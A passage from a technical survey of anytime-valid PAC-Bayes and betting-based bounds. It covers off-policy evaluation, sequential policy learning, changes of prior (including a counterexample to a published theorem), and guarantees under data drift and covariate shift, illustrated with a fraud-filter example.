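The worst-case variance 1/ε can be far too pessimistic. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a trial in which most patients receive a new treatment with probability 1/5, but a small high-risk group receives it with probability 1/1,000. Nearly all the weights for the new treatment are 5, yet any bound based on ε has to allow for weights of 1,000.

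Betting avoids this problem. For any λ > 0, the factor 1 + λw_i r_i has conditional mean 1 + λv(π). The product of the ratios

(1 + λw_i r_i)/(1 + λv(π))

is therefore a nonnegative martingale that starts at 1, however large the weights may be. By Ville's inequality and log(1 + y) ≤ y, with probability at least 1 − δ, at every n,

v(π) ≥ (1/(λn)) Σ log(1 + λw_i r_i) − log(1/δ)/(λn).

The first term on the right is the logarithmic smoothing estimate from *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning* (Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues, 2024). The paper derives it differently, by looking for the tightest bound in a family that includes clipping, and proves a slightly stronger inequality for independent data at a fixed sample size. With λ = 0.01, the estimate counts a weighted reward of 1 as 0.995, one of 20 as 18.2 and one of 1,000 as 240.

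Since log(1 + y) ≥ y − y²/2 for y ≥ 0, this lower bound is below the plain importance-weighted estimate by at most

(λ/2) × (average of the observed (w_i r_i)²) + log(1/δ)/(λn).

For n = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and λ = 0.01, this quantity is 0.13 if the average square is 20, which is its largest expected value in the example with 20 warnings. If the target policy resembles the logging policy and the average square is 2, the quantity is 0.04.

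Each ratio in the product equals 1 + λ′(w_i r_i − v(π)) with λ′ = λ/(1 + λv(π)), so logarithmic smoothing is a constant bet in the game from the coin-betting section. *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (2021) allowed the bet to change from round to round, for independent data and one fixed logging policy. Its intervals were tight in experiments, but the paper has no theorem on their width. Waudby-Smith and colleagues extended the method to logging policies that adapt. They get an upper bound on the value by applying the same argument to 1 − r_i.

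They also reduce the variance by predicting rewards. If r̂_i(x, a) is a prediction made before round i, then

w_i(r_i − r̂_i(x_i, a_i)) + Σ_a π(a|x_i) r̂_i(x_i, a)

has the same mean as w_i r_i whether or not the prediction is good. If it is good, the large weight multiplies only a small error. The sum can be negative, however, which restricts the bets, so Waudby-Smith and colleagues cap the prediction when the weight is large. In their simulations, where rewards were easy to predict, this narrowed the intervals for large samples but could widen them for small ones.

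The company can update these intervals while the experiment runs and switch to the new policy as soon as it is confident that the new one is better. It can also bound the gain directly. With a single logging policy, (w_i − 1)r_i has mean v(π) minus the logging policy's value and is never below −1, which is enough to construct a bet.

If the policy's value changes over time, betting on a constant value can fail, as it did in a simulation with an abrupt change after 1,000 rounds. Waudby-Smith and colleagues provide an empirical Bernstein confidence sequence for this case, which covers the average value so far. The intervals can be read as what would have happened under the new policy only if past actions do not affect later contexts and rewards. If fraudsters rewrite their messages in response to the warnings, the intervals remain valid for the policy's value in the rounds that occurred, but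 a different series of warnings might have led to different messages.

### A policy learned from the log

The bounds for a fixed policy have no KL term and are valid for a target policy that the company chose without looking at the log. Picking the policy with the highest estimate in the log favours policies whose estimates are high by luck, as with the best-scoring filter in the first section, and a few rounds with large weights can make this worse. The penalty therefore depends on how the company chose the policy, as the table shows for n = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and λ = 0.01.

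| How the company chose the policy | Penalty | Penalty/(λn) |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the log | log(1/δ) = 3.0 | 0.03 |
| From a list of 100, using the log | log(100/δ) = 7.6 | 0.08 |
| Learned from the log, KL(ρ‖ν) = 5 | KL(ρ‖ν) + log(1/δ) = 8.0 | 0.08 |
| Learned from the log, KL(ρ‖ν) = 50 | KL(ρ‖ν) + log(1/δ) = 53.0 | 0.53 |

For the last two rows, Sakhi and colleagues represent a policy as a distribution ρ over deterministic rules, so that π_ρ(a|x) is the probability that a rule drawn from ρ chooses a. A rule's weight is 1/q_i(a_i|x_i) if it agrees with the logged action and 0 otherwise. Averaging the logarithms over ρ gives, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every ρ,

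v(π_ρ) ≥ (1/(λn)) Σ π_ρ(a_i|x_i) log(1 + λr_i/q_i(a_i|x_i)) − (KL(ρ‖ν) + log(1/δ))/(λn).

The company can learn a policy by maximising the right-hand side. This approach is called pessimistic because it picks the policy with the best guaranteed performance instead of the best estimated performance. The prior is usually a distribution that reproduces the logging policy, so the penalty discourages policies for which the log contains little data.

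Averaging over rules has a drawback besides the KL term. If the target policy matches a uniform logging policy over 20 warnings, every importance weight is 1. But the formula smooths the individual rules' weights of 20, which can lower the estimate by up to 0.1 when λ = 0.01.

The company could avoid the KL term by learning a policy from half of the log and evaluating it on the other half. For bounds whose margin depends on the penalty divided by the sample size, such as Bernstein's with the best λ, the held-out half gives a narrower margin whenever KL(ρ‖ν) exceeds log(1/δ), which is 3.0 here. But the policy then learns from only half of the data. With a PAC-Bayes bound, the company can use the whole log for both learning and evaluation, and can revise the policy without fresh data for each version.

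Sakhi and colleagues tested logarithmic smoothing on logs that they simulated from labelled datasets, treating each label as an action, so they knew the logging probabilities exactly. For evaluation they used 11 datasets and about 500 combinations of policies and noise levels. The table gives the distance between the bound and the true value on one of these datasets, kropt, as a percentage of the true value.

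| Bound | 256 rounds | 2,048 rounds | 16,384 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic smoothing | 36% | 16% | 3.5% |
| Implicit exploration, which adds a constant to each logging probability | 37% | 17% | 4.1% |
| Empirical Bernstein with clipped weights | 92% | 44% | 14% |

Another experiment compared several methods for choosing among four policies, including the logging policy, in 110 trials. Methods that picked the policy with the highest estimate sometimes chose one worse than the logging policy. The pessimistic methods never did, and among them logarithmic smoothing found the best policy most often.

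To learn policies, they maximised the PAC-Bayes bound in 200 scenarios based on four datasets. On average, the learned policy achieved 37% of the possible improvement over the logging policy, and the bound guaranteed 26%. The guarantee was much better than those from four earlier PAC-Bayes bounds, though the policies learned with implicit exploration performed about as well.

### Learning from successive deployments

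Companies often deploy a learned policy, use it to collect a new log, and retrain on all the data collected so far. Haddouche and Sakhi (2026), in *Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing*, prove that the PAC-Bayes bound above then holds simultaneously after every batch, with no additional penalty. The martingale argument allows the logging policy to change, but the prior and λ must stay fixed. The paper's convergence rate of 1/√n after n total rounds requires λ = 1/√n, so n must be chosen in advance.

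The smoothing term remains even when the deployed policies are optimal. Haddouche and Sakhi therefore also bound the difference between a new policy's value and the average value of the policies deployed so far. Their adjusted estimator uses (w_i − 1)r_i, the quantity that Waudby-Smith and colleagues use for the gain from switching policies. As the deployed policies approach a deterministic optimum, the estimator's weights approach 1 and its variance approaches 0.

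For batches of m rounds and any α < 1 fixed beforehand, the policy trained on k + 1 batches has a value within

C_α/(√m (k + 1)^α)

of the optimum, with probability at least 1 − δ for all k together. This is a faster rate in the number of batches when α > ½. It requires a gap between the best action and the others in a share of contexts, and policies that always give the best action some minimum probability. The constant C_α is very large. With ten actions, a gap of 0.6, a minimum probability of 10%, a divergence of 5, δ = 0.05 and α = 0.75, it is about 111,000. With batches of 10,000 rounds, the bound on the shortfall would drop below 1 only after more than 11,000 deployments.

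The practical gains appeared much sooner. Haddouche and Sakhi simulated logs from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with ten labels, and CIFAR100, a set of photographs with 100 labels. They started from a uniform policy and varied the number of deployments while keeping the total number of rounds fixed. Because of added noise, even a perfect policy would average a reward of 0.80.

| Deployments | MNIST, original | MNIST, adjusted | CIFAR100, original | CIFAR100, adjusted |
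|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.674 | 0.678 | 0.197 | 0.207 |
| 5 | 0.758 | 0.766 | 0.344 | 0.380 |
| 10 | 0.782 | 0.791 | 0.406 | 0.455 |
| 100 | 0.781 | 0.789 | 0.508 | 0.558 |

Most of the improvement comes from collecting better data. A uniform policy on CIFAR100 tries the correct label once in 100 rounds, but each retrained policy tries it more often. The adjustment adds about one point on MNIST and up to five on CIFAR100. With ten deployments on four image datasets, the adjusted method outperformed SCRM, a sequential method from 2023 that trains only on the latest batch.

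## Can the prior, the posterior and the model change as data arrive?

Haddouche and Sakhi's policy changed after every batch, but their prior stayed fixed. A company that runs a filter for years will also want to change the prior as it learns which filters work, and to replace the software around them. Time-uniform bounds allow some of these changes without a penalty, but others add a logarithmic term to the bound or require the company to set aside old data.

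### A new posterior after every message

Under the general theorem, the company can already adopt a new posterior ρ_t after every message. The bound's complexity term is KL(ρ_t‖ν), which depends on the current posterior and not on how often the posterior has changed.

The bound at time t concerns the current posterior's average risk over all messages so far, including those that arrived before the company adopted that posterior. Suppose filter A fails on 40% of messages and filter B on 10%, and the company uses A for the first message and B for the second. If ρ_2 puts all its weight on B, the bound limits B's average risk over both messages, which is 10%. The average risk of the filters the company used is 25%. If the company had used B first and then A, that average would still be 25%, but the bound would concern A's risk of 40%.

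The first quantity matters for deciding whether to keep the current filter, and the second for estimating how much fraud got through. A separate bound covers the second. If the company fixes ρ_i before message i arrives, the gap E_ρi[D_i(θ)] has mean zero given the past and lies in an interval of length 1. Hoeffding's lemma and Ville's inequality then show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, at every t,

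(1/t) Σ E_ρi[μ_i(θ)] ≤ (1/t) Σ E_ρi[f(Z_i, θ)] + λ/8 + log(1/δ)/(λt).

This bound has no KL term, because each posterior is scored only on a message that was not used to choose it. At 10,000 messages with δ = 0.05 and the best λ, the margin is 1.2 percentage points, compared with 2.0 for a single posterior with a KL divergence of 5.

If ρ_i may also depend on message i, the company needs a prior ν_i fixed before that message, and the change of measure adds KL(ρ_i‖ν_i) at every step, which widens the margin by Σ KL(ρ_i‖ν_i)/(λt). Haddouche and Guedj proved bounds of this kind, and *Forgetting, Ignorance or Myopia* (2024) uses one for a learner that moves through a series of tasks, with one predictable sequence serving as both the priors and the posteriors. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Recursive PAC-Bayes*, point out that the confidence in such bounds comes mainly from averaging over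 many posteriors, so a good average is weak evidence about the latest one.

### A published theorem that fails

A better prior lowers the KL divergence, so it is tempting to learn one from the messages seen so far and continue with the same bound. Theorem 6.5 of Chugg and colleagues (Theorem 40 in the journal version) appears to allow this. It says that after k changes of prior, each based only on past data, every posterior satisfies

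E_ρ[P_t(θ)] ≤ KL(ρ‖ν_k) + log((k + 1)(k + 2)/δ),

where ν_k is the latest prior and P_t(θ) still counts every message since the first.

*Reusing Statistical Guarantees Under Change* (Li and Chen, 2026) proves that this is false. The counterexample amounts to a lottery with 256 tickets, each bought for one pound. After the draw, one ticket is worth 255.745 pounds and the others are worth a tenth of a penny each, so every ticket is a fair bet. The analyst then moves all of the prior and posterior to the winning ticket, which makes the divergence between them zero. The theorem implies that, with probability at least 95%, the winning ticket is worth at most 6/0.05 = 120 pounds, but it is always worth 255.745 pounds. In a large enough lottery, the winning ticket's value exceeds any other limit that depends only on δ and the number of changes.

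The same failure can occur with filters. Suppose that 10,000 filters each have a true error rate of 30% and make their mistakes independently. After 1,000 messages, the company puts its prior on the filter with the fewest errors. With a suitable λ, the printed theorem gives a margin of 4.9 points, so it fails if any filter made 251 errors or fewer. Each filter has only about a 0.03% chance of making so few errors, but the chance that at least one of the 10,000 does is more than 90%.

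The published proof is correct that the averaged process is a supermartingale once the new prior is in place, but it applies Ville's inequality as if this process started at 1. The average under a prior chosen for past success may start far above 1, as with the 100 gamblers in an earlier section. Requiring the new prior to give some weight to every filter does not fix this. In the lottery, a prior that puts three quarters of its weight on the winner and one quarter on the original prior still breaks the limit every time.

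### Restarting the count

One valid repair is to count only the messages that arrive after the change. Let T_k be the time of the kth change, with T_0 = 0, and let the company choose ν_k using anything in the first T_k messages. For t ≥ T_k, define

N_{k,t} = E_νk[exp(λ Σ D_i(θ) − λ²(t − T_k)/8)],

with the sum running from i = T_k + 1 to t. At t = T_k the sum is empty, so N_{k,t} equals 1 whatever prior the company chose. Given the first T_k messages, ν_k is a fixed distribution. The averages over data and predictors can therefore trade places, and N_{k,t} is a nonnegative supermartingale from then on.

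Give prior k a failure probability of δ/((k + 1)(k + 2)). By Ville's inequality, N_{k,t} ever reaches (k + 1)(k + 2)/δ with at most that probability. These probabilities add up to at most δ, because

1/((k + 1)(k + 2)) = 1/(k + 1) − 1/(k + 2),

and successive terms cancel. The change of measure then shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every k, every t > T_k and every ρ, the average conditional risk since the change is at most the observed error since the change plus

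λ/8 + (KL(ρ‖ν_k) + log(1/δ) + log((k + 1)(k + 2)))/(λ(t − T_k)).

The logarithm printed in Theorem 6.5 is therefore right, but both the observed error and the divisor must leave out the first T_k messages. Those messages affect the new bound only through the prior. The company may also choose a new λ at each change, because λ is then fixed before the messages it applies to.

Li and Chen give another repair, which keeps all the data and adds log S_k to the right-hand side of the printed inequality. S_k is the average wealth exp(P_t(θ)) under the new prior at the moment of the change. In a risk bound this wealth depends on the unknown conditional risks, so the company cannot calculate S_k. Li and Chen also show that the repair is algebraically the same as restarting after reweighting ν_k by each predictor's past wealth, so it has no advantage over a restart with a suitably chosen prior.

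A cruder method caps the factor by which the new prior can raise any predictor's weight. If the cap is a number C fixed in advance, adding log C to the KL term is enough. Moving all the weight to one of 100 equally weighted filters requires C = 100, and log 100 is exactly the KL penalty the company was trying to avoid.

### When a new prior is worth its cost

The term log((k + 1)(k + 2)) is 0.7 before any change, 1.8 after one, 4.9 after ten and 9.2 after 100. Whether the increase is worthwhile depends on how much the new prior reduces the KL divergence.

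With 100 filters, the divergence is already small under equal weights, at 4.6 for a posterior on the best filter. If the company learns a prior that puts 90% of its weight on that filter, the divergence falls by 4.5, to 0.1. One change adds a penalty of 1.8, so the sum of the penalty terms falls from 7.6 to 4.9. Since the margin depends on that sum divided by the number of messages counted, the change narrows the margin only if it discards less than about 36% of the messages. After ten changes, the logarithm alone exceeds the reduction in divergence.

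Neural networks can gain much more from a prior learned from data. On MNIST, Wu and colleagues trained a randomised network on 60,000 images with a prior fixed in advance, and its divergence was about 1,400. When they learned the prior from half of the images, the divergence on the other half was about 24. The guaranteed error rate fell from 45.7% to 40.8%, although the error rate on test images rose from 33.5% to 37.1%. Even the 9.2 for 100 changes is negligible next to a reduction in divergence of well over 1,000.

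Changing the prior often loosens the bound, mainly because each change restarts the message count. If a company replaces its prior every 1,000 messages, then after 100 changes and another 1,000 messages, its newest bound has a margin of 7.8 points even if the divergence is zero. A company that kept its first prior, with a divergence of 5, would by then have a margin of about 0.6 points. Earlier bounds remain valid after a change, so if the risk is constant, the first company can keep updating all its bounds and report the smallest.

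### A fixed filter in a changing pipeline

The supermartingale bounds allow the loss function to change between messages, so they also cover a filter whose settings stay the same while the software around it changes. Suppose the company upgrades the program that extracts text from attachments. Let f_i(Z, θ) be 1 if filter θ, running with the version in use at step i, gets message Z wrong, and 0 otherwise. The losses stay between 0 and 1, so the bound gains no extra term, however many upgrades the company makes.

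The bound limits the average risk over the versions that were in use. If the filter failed on 1% of 900 messages under the old version and fails on 5% of 100 messages under the new one, the average over all 1,000 messages is 1.4%. To bound the risk of the new version alone, the company must restart the bound at the upgrade, which adds the same logarithmic term as a new prior. If the engineers used the old messages to develop the new version, the company cannot run those messages through it to get more data for the bound, because the new version may simply fit them well.

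Retraining a filter within the same family changes only the posterior. If the company switches to a model with a different architecture, the original prior gives that model no weight, so the divergence is infinite. The company then needs a new prior and a new count, unless it planned ahead, for instance by treating the whole procedure, including the rule for switching architectures, as one predictor from the start.

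### Recursive PAC-Bayes

Restarting wastes information. After 50,000 messages, the company knows a good deal about how well its old posterior performs, but the new bound uses that posterior only as a prior and leaves out what the company has learned about its performance. Wu and colleagues found a way to carry the old guarantee forward when the data are drawn independently from one distribution.

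Split the data into S_1 and S_2, and learn a distribution π from S_1. For any number γ chosen without looking at S_2, the risk of the final posterior is

E_ρ[R(θ)] = (E_ρ[R(θ)] − γE_π[R(θ)]) + γE_π[R(θ)].

The last term is γ times the risk of π. Since π is a posterior relative to the original prior, an ordinary PAC-Bayes bound applies to it and can use all the data, including S_1. The bracketed term is an excess loss, for which π is the prior and S_2 is the data. If the data are split into more than two parts, the same decomposition applies to E_π[R(θ)], and so on back to the first stage.

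An excess loss can be easier to bound than a plain loss because two good classifiers often fail on the same items. To estimate it, the analyst draws one classifier from ρ and one from π for each data point. With γ = ½, the difference between the first loss and half the second is −½, 0, ½ or 1. Wu and colleagues write this difference as −½ plus half the number of thresholds it reaches among 0, ½ and 1. They apply the PAC-Bayes-kl inequality separately to the indicator for each threshold, which exploits a small variance better than a single bound on the whole range would.

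The idea grew out of *PAC-Bayes Un-Expected Bernstein Inequality* by Mhammedi, Grünwald and Guedj (2019), which used priors learned from each half of the sample and compared the posterior with one fixed reference rule learned from part of the data. The recursion replaces this rule with a distribution that has its own guarantee.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, with 60,000 training images each. They set γ = ½ throughout and made the later stages larger. With eight stages, the first had 469 images and the last 30,000. The table gives averages over five runs, and each bound holds with probability at least 96.5%.

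| Method | MNIST test error | MNIST bound | Fashion-MNIST test error | Fashion-MNIST bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior fixed in advance | 33.5% | 45.7% | 38.4% | 46.4% |
| Prior from half the data | 37.1% | 40.8% | 41.3% | 44.0% |
| Prior and reference rule from half the data | 15.1% | 19.2% | 28.5% | 34.2% |
| Recursive, 2 stages | 13.9% | 32.1% | 26.6% | 40.4% |
| Recursive, 4 stages | 10.9% | 20.3% | 21.3% | 29.3% |
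| Recursive, 6 stages | 10.1% | 16.6% | 19.8% | 25.5% |
| Recursive, 8 stages | 9.7% | 15.8% | 19.2% | 24.2% |

With two stages, the recursion gave a much looser bound than the reference-rule method, and on MNIST it needed six stages to give a tighter one. More stages help because each one shrinks the contribution of a poor early bound. In the eight-stage MNIST run, the first bound was 61.2%, but it was halved seven times and so added only about half a percentage point to the final bound of 15.8%. The divergence between successive distributions also fell, from about 1,800 at the second stage to 18 at the last.

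Much of the improvement comes from better classifiers. On MNIST, the eight-stage recursion gave a looser bound, 6.1 points above test error compared with 4.1 for the reference-rule method. On Fashion-MNIST, its bound was slightly tighter, with a gap of 5.0 points compared with 5.7. These networks are also weak for MNIST, where ordinary networks have error rates below 2%. *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates* (2025) restates the recursion for general losses and uses it to certify policies learned by reinforcement learning.

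Recursive PAC-Bayes is a fixed-time bound. Its guarantee covers all stages together, but the analyst must fix the total sample size, the number of stages and the data split in advance. As *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) notes, the union bound over every sample size can be applied to any standard PAC-Bayes bound. For 60,000 images, it would add 22.5 to the penalty at each stage, a noticeable increase at the last of the eight stages, where the existing penalty is about 31.

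Because each stage's prior is fixed before that stage's data arrive, a supermartingale that starts with the stage could also bound the excess loss at every later time. Wu and colleagues mention that martingale methods fit their decomposition, but they use only the basic version and leave sequential data to future work.

Even a time-uniform version would need each predictor's risk to stay constant. The first bound in the recursion uses an average over all the data, but each excess loss is computed only on data from its own stage onwards. If the old posterior's risk has risen since the first stage, its average over all the data understates its risk in the later period, and adding the terms no longer gives a valid bound on the new posterior's risk.

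## What does a sequential bound guarantee when the data drift?

The supermartingale bounds do not require data from a single source, so they still hold when the data drift. For a fixed predictor θ, they limit R_t(θ), the average of the conditional risks μ_i(θ) over the steps so far. This average equals the current and future risk if the risk is constant, but it may be far from both under drift.

### A true certificate for a failing filter

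Suppose a filter has a 0.1% chance of failing on each of the first 9,000 messages. Fraudsters then find a new wording, and the chance rises to 2% for each of the next 1,000. The filter's average conditional risk is (9 + 20)/10,000 = 0.29%. If the company observes 29 failures, the unexpected Bernstein bound with λ = ½ and δ = 0.05 gives an upper limit of 0.46% on this average for a single filter chosen beforehand. The company can correctly certify an average failure rate below 0.5%, even though the current rate is 2%.

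The longer the filter has worked well, the more slowly the average reacts to a change. If the failure rate rises to 2% after the filter has worked well for 9,000 messages, the true average takes another 2,400 messages to reach 0.5%. If the filter had worked well for 90,000 messages, this would take 24,000.

The certificate does imply a weak limit on the recent past. If the conditional risks average at most 0.46% over 10,000 messages, they add up to at most 46. Since none of them can be negative, the last 1,000 also add up to at most 46, so their average is at most 4.6%. The average over the last 46 could still be 100%. The certificate does not bound the next message's conditional risk, because the sum does not include it.

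Drift also means the company can't keep reporting the smallest bound so far, as it could if the risk were constant. In this example, the bound after 9,000 messages was 0.21%, which was correct for the average up to then, but by 10,000 messages the average had risen to 0.29%.

### Which bounds still limit the average

| Bound | What it limits when the conditional risk changes |
|---|---|
| Sub-Gaussian, Bernstein or unexpected Bernstein, constant λ | plain average |
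| Normal mixture, or stitching with a constant λ in each bound | plain average |
| A different λ_i at each step | average weighted by λ_i |
| Betting against a fixed limit with changing stakes | average weighted by the stakes |
| Time-uniform kl and coin-betting, as published | no general guarantee |
| kl form with a fixed γ, derived below | plain average |

Mixtures keep the plain average because each process in the mixture has a constant λ. *Time-uniform central limit theory, asymptotic confidence sequences, and anytime-valid causal inference* (Waudby-Smith, Arbour and colleagues, 2021) also gives an approximate confidence sequence, for large samples, for the running average of changing conditional means.

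With λ_i proportional to 1/√i, the last 1,000 messages in the example have 5% of the weight instead of 10%, and the weighted average is 0.20%. An increasing λ_i would give recent messages more weight, but the penalty Σλ_i²/8 grows with the square of λ_i. If λ_i grows exponentially, the margin is narrow only near the sample size for which the company tuned λ_i.

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) applies a PAC-Bayes certificate to an agent that generates its own data stream. The method freezes the prior because the agent's evolving policy depends on the data. At each evaluation, it resets λ to the value that minimises the bound. The argument for a single λ does not justify this step. However, if the certificate scores all t steps, the resulting margin is √((KL(ρ‖ν) + log(2√t/δ))/(2t)), and the normal mixture with β = 16 justifies almost exactly that margin at every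 time.

Stakes that adapt to the data can distort the average risk more than a fixed schedule does. *Anytime Safe PAC Efficient Reasoning* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that sends each query to either a faster language model or a slower "thinking" model, depending on whether an uncertainty score passes a threshold. For each candidate threshold, an imaginary bettor stakes money on the loss being below a limit ε. The system may use a threshold once its bettor's wealth is high enough. The paper proves that, for an arbitrary stream, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen threshold's stake-weighted average conditional risk is at most ε at every time.

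Dividing each betting factor 1 + λ_i(ε − loss) by its conditional mean, 1 + λ_i(ε − μ_i), gives factors whose product is a martingale. By Ville's inequality, the wealth is therefore unlikely ever to exceed 1/δ times the product of these means, which is at most exp(Σλ_i(ε − μ_i)). High wealth is thus strong evidence that Σλ_i(ε − μ_i) is positive, so that the average of the conditional mean losses μ_i, weighted by the stakes λ_i, is below ε. But the recommended betting rule sets the stake to zero whenever the estimated losses so far exceed ε on average, so steps taken during such a period have no weight. With constant stakes, the weighted average would equal the plain average.

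In an experiment with increasingly difficult queries, the method kept the average loss since the start below the 5% limit, while a threshold calibrated on earlier, easier queries did not. The experiment did not measure the current loss separately. Yu and colleagues also recommend a more efficient rule for practical use and cite these experiments in its support. The theorem for that rule assumes independent queries from one source.

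### A kl bound that survives drift

The published time-uniform kl and coin-betting bounds do not cover drift, because their proofs compare every loss with the same risk. Under drift, a bettor who changes stakes can even reject a true claim about the average. For example, the filter's true average failure rate over the 10,000 messages is 0.29%. If a bettor tests that figure using the best constant stake for the first 9,000 messages and then the best one for the last 1,000, the expected log wealth is about 29, and 3.0 is enough to reject the figure at the 5% level.

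A modest change repairs the kl form. Fix γ between 0 and 1, and for each predictor form the product of the factors

(1 − γf(Z_i, θ))/(1 − γμ_i(θ)).

Each factor has a conditional mean of 1 however the risk moves, so the general theorem of Chugg and colleagues applies. Since the logarithm is concave, Σ log(1 − γμ_i(θ)) is at most t log(1 − γR_t(θ)). It follows that, for losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, at every t and for every ρ,

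E_ρ[R_t(θ)] ≤ (1 − e^(−x))/γ, where x = −log(1 − γ) E_ρ[R̂_t(θ)] + L/t

and L = KL(ρ‖ν) + log(1/δ) as before. Catoni's 2007 monograph has a fixed-time bound of the same form.

For 0/1 losses, the unexpected Bernstein bound with λ = γ is x/γ, which is at least as large as the kl bound. The two are close for a filter that rarely fails. For a filter that fails on half of 10,000 messages, with γ = ⅓ and a divergence of 5, the kl bound is 55.2% and the unexpected Bernstein bound is 61.1%. The best γ for the observed error would make them equal, but the company must choose γ beforehand. Trying ten values from a fixed list adds log 10 ≈ 2.3 to L.

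### Assumptions that allow a statement about the future

No calculation on past losses alone can rule out a sudden change tomorrow. If the company assumes that the conditional risk is constant, the average is also the next message's risk. A weaker assumption is that each filter's conditional risk changes by at most Δ from one message to the next. The next risk is then at most Δ(m + 1)/2 above the average over the last m messages. For a window length m and a best λ chosen in advance, the total margin is about

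√(L/(2m)) + Δm/2.

A longer window reduces the first term and increases the second. The best window length is (L/(2Δ²))^(1/3). With L = 8.0 and a drift of at most one percentage point per 10,000 messages, this is about 15,900 messages, and the margin is 2.4 points. If the risk can change ten times as fast, the best window has 3,400 messages and the margin is 5.1 points. Older data cannot reduce these margins. For a filter with a 1% failure rate, the kl form above gives a smaller margin of about 0.9 points at the slower rate of drift.

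Recent work places such limits on whole distributions. *Don't Look Back in Anger* (2025) assumes that the next period's distribution is not too far from past ones, and weights old samples accordingly. Its guarantees do not apply directly if the drift limit holds only with high probability. Another common measure of drift is the discrepancy, the largest difference between two times in the expected loss of any predictor in a class. According to *Fast Rates for Nonstationary Weighted Risk Minimization* (2026), bounds based on the discrepancy are meaningful only if the drift rate is restricted or the discrepancy is small over some look-back window.

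The company may also cause some of the drift. *Learning under Distributional Drift* (2025) distinguishes outside changes from those that respond to the learner's actions, and its bound includes their average rate. If fraudsters rewrite their messages whenever the company improves its filter, a drift limit estimated during a quiet period may not hold after an update.

*Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (2026) instead assumes that the environment switches between regimes with explicit transition probabilities. For example, if the filter's failure rate is 0.1% in normal conditions and 2% during an attack, a 5% chance of an attack tomorrow gives an expected failure rate of about 0.2% for that day. This calculation covers only the kinds of attack that the company has included in its model.

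### Reweighting old messages when only the inputs change

Sometimes the company knows how the inputs have changed. Suppose 10% of the messages in its labelled archive have attachments, but 40% of current messages do. The filter fails on 1% of plain messages and 5% of those with attachments. Its failure rate is 1.4% on the archive and 2.6% on current messages.

Statisticians call this covariate shift if the distribution of labels for any given message stays the same. Write Q for the archive's distribution and P for the current one. The density ratio r(z) = dP/dQ is the factor by which a message z has become more or less common. For every loss f with a finite mean,

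E_P[f(Z, θ)] = E_Q[r(Z)f(Z, θ)].

The ratio is 0.6/0.9 = ⅔ for plain messages and 0.4/0.1 = 4 for those with attachments. The weighted failure rate on the archive is then 0.9 × ⅔ × 1% + 0.1 × 4 × 5% = 2.6%, as it should be. This is the same calculation as importance weighting for actions, applied to messages.

Uneven weights make the estimate noisier. The effective sample size, (Σr(Z_i))²/Σr(Z_i)², is about half the actual size in this example. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) notes that if the losses are at most B and the weights at most W, the weighted losses can be as large as WB. A bound that uses only the range is therefore four times as wide here.

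Enabe and Provasi (2026), in *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift*, combine this weighting with a time-uniform bound. They train a neural network r̂ to approximate the ratio, and require its average over the archive to be 1 and selected weighted averages to match those of the new data. The target risk then splits into two parts:

E_P[f(Z, θ)] = E_Q[r̂(Z)f(Z, θ)] + E_Q[(r(Z) − r̂(Z))f(Z, θ)].

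The first part is the risk that the PAC-Bayes bound controls. The second is a bias caused by errors in the estimated ratio r̂, and more labelled archive data cannot reduce this bias while r̂ stays fixed.

Their theorem requires independent archive data, a ratio learned from separate data, and weighted losses between 0 and 1. It divides time into blocks T_k that grow by a fixed factor, with a failure probability δ_k for each. With probability at least 1 − δ, from a chosen starting size onwards and for every posterior, the weighted risk exceeds its observed value by at most

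√((KL(ρ‖ν) + log(1/δ_k) + log|T_k| + log t + 2)/(2t − 1)),

where |T_k| is the number of sample sizes in the block that contains t. The target risk is at most this bound plus the bias.

The paper states that making the bound hold at every time widens it by a factor of order √(log log t), but the proof divides δ among all the sample sizes in each block, which adds a term to the numerator that grows like log t. With doubling blocks that start at 100, this term is 13.6 at 10,000 messages and 23.3 at a million. Stitching added only 5.8 at 10,000. With a divergence of 5 and δ = 0.05, the margin at 10,000 messages is 4.1 points. If the weights can reach 5, the company must divide the weighted losses by 5 to apply the theorem, and the margin becomes 20 points.

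The bias can matter just as much. In a test with two normal distributions, where the true ratio was known, the best network had a root-mean-square error of 0.08. For a filter that fails on 1% of the archive, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the resulting bias to 0.08 × √0.01, or 0.8 percentage points. In practice the company doesn't know the true ratio, so it cannot calculate this limit.

Enabe and Provasi also tested the method on records from a Portuguese bank's marketing calls, split by date, and on US census data, with one state as the source and another as the target. They ran each split ten times and checked whether the bound was at least as large as the error on held-out target data. The anytime column gives the share of all combinations of run and sample size in which the bound held. This is an easier test than requiring the bound to hold at every sample size in a run.

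| Split | Change in share of positive labels | Fixed-time bound held | Anytime bound held |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York to Vermont, Texas to Wyoming, California to New York | little or none | 100% | 100% |
| Florida to Alaska | 6 points | 40% | 100% |
| California to South Dakota | 14 points | 30% | 77% |
| Bank calls, earlier to later | 42 points | 0% | 2.5% |

The anytime bound held more often because it is wider. Enabe and Provasi attribute the failures to changes in how labels depend on inputs, which would violate the covariate-shift assumption. The pattern fits that explanation but doesn't establish it, because the share of positive labels can also change under pure covariate shift. For instance, if messages with attachments are more often fraudulent, the share of fraudulent messages rises when a larger share of messages have attachments.

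Clipping is another possible cause, because the experiments capped every weight at 5. The share of positive labels in the bank data rose from 8.7% to 50.6%. Even if the covariate shift assumption held, the true weights would have to average 5.8 over the positive source records, so the capped weights could not match the target data.

The company needs labels for current messages to check whether labels still depend on messages in the same way, and with enough of those labels it could bound the current risk directly. The method also cannot cover messages of a kind that never appeared in the archive, such as a new type of fraud, because no finite weight can represent them. It handles only one target distribution, and Enabe and Provasi leave continually drifting targets to future work.

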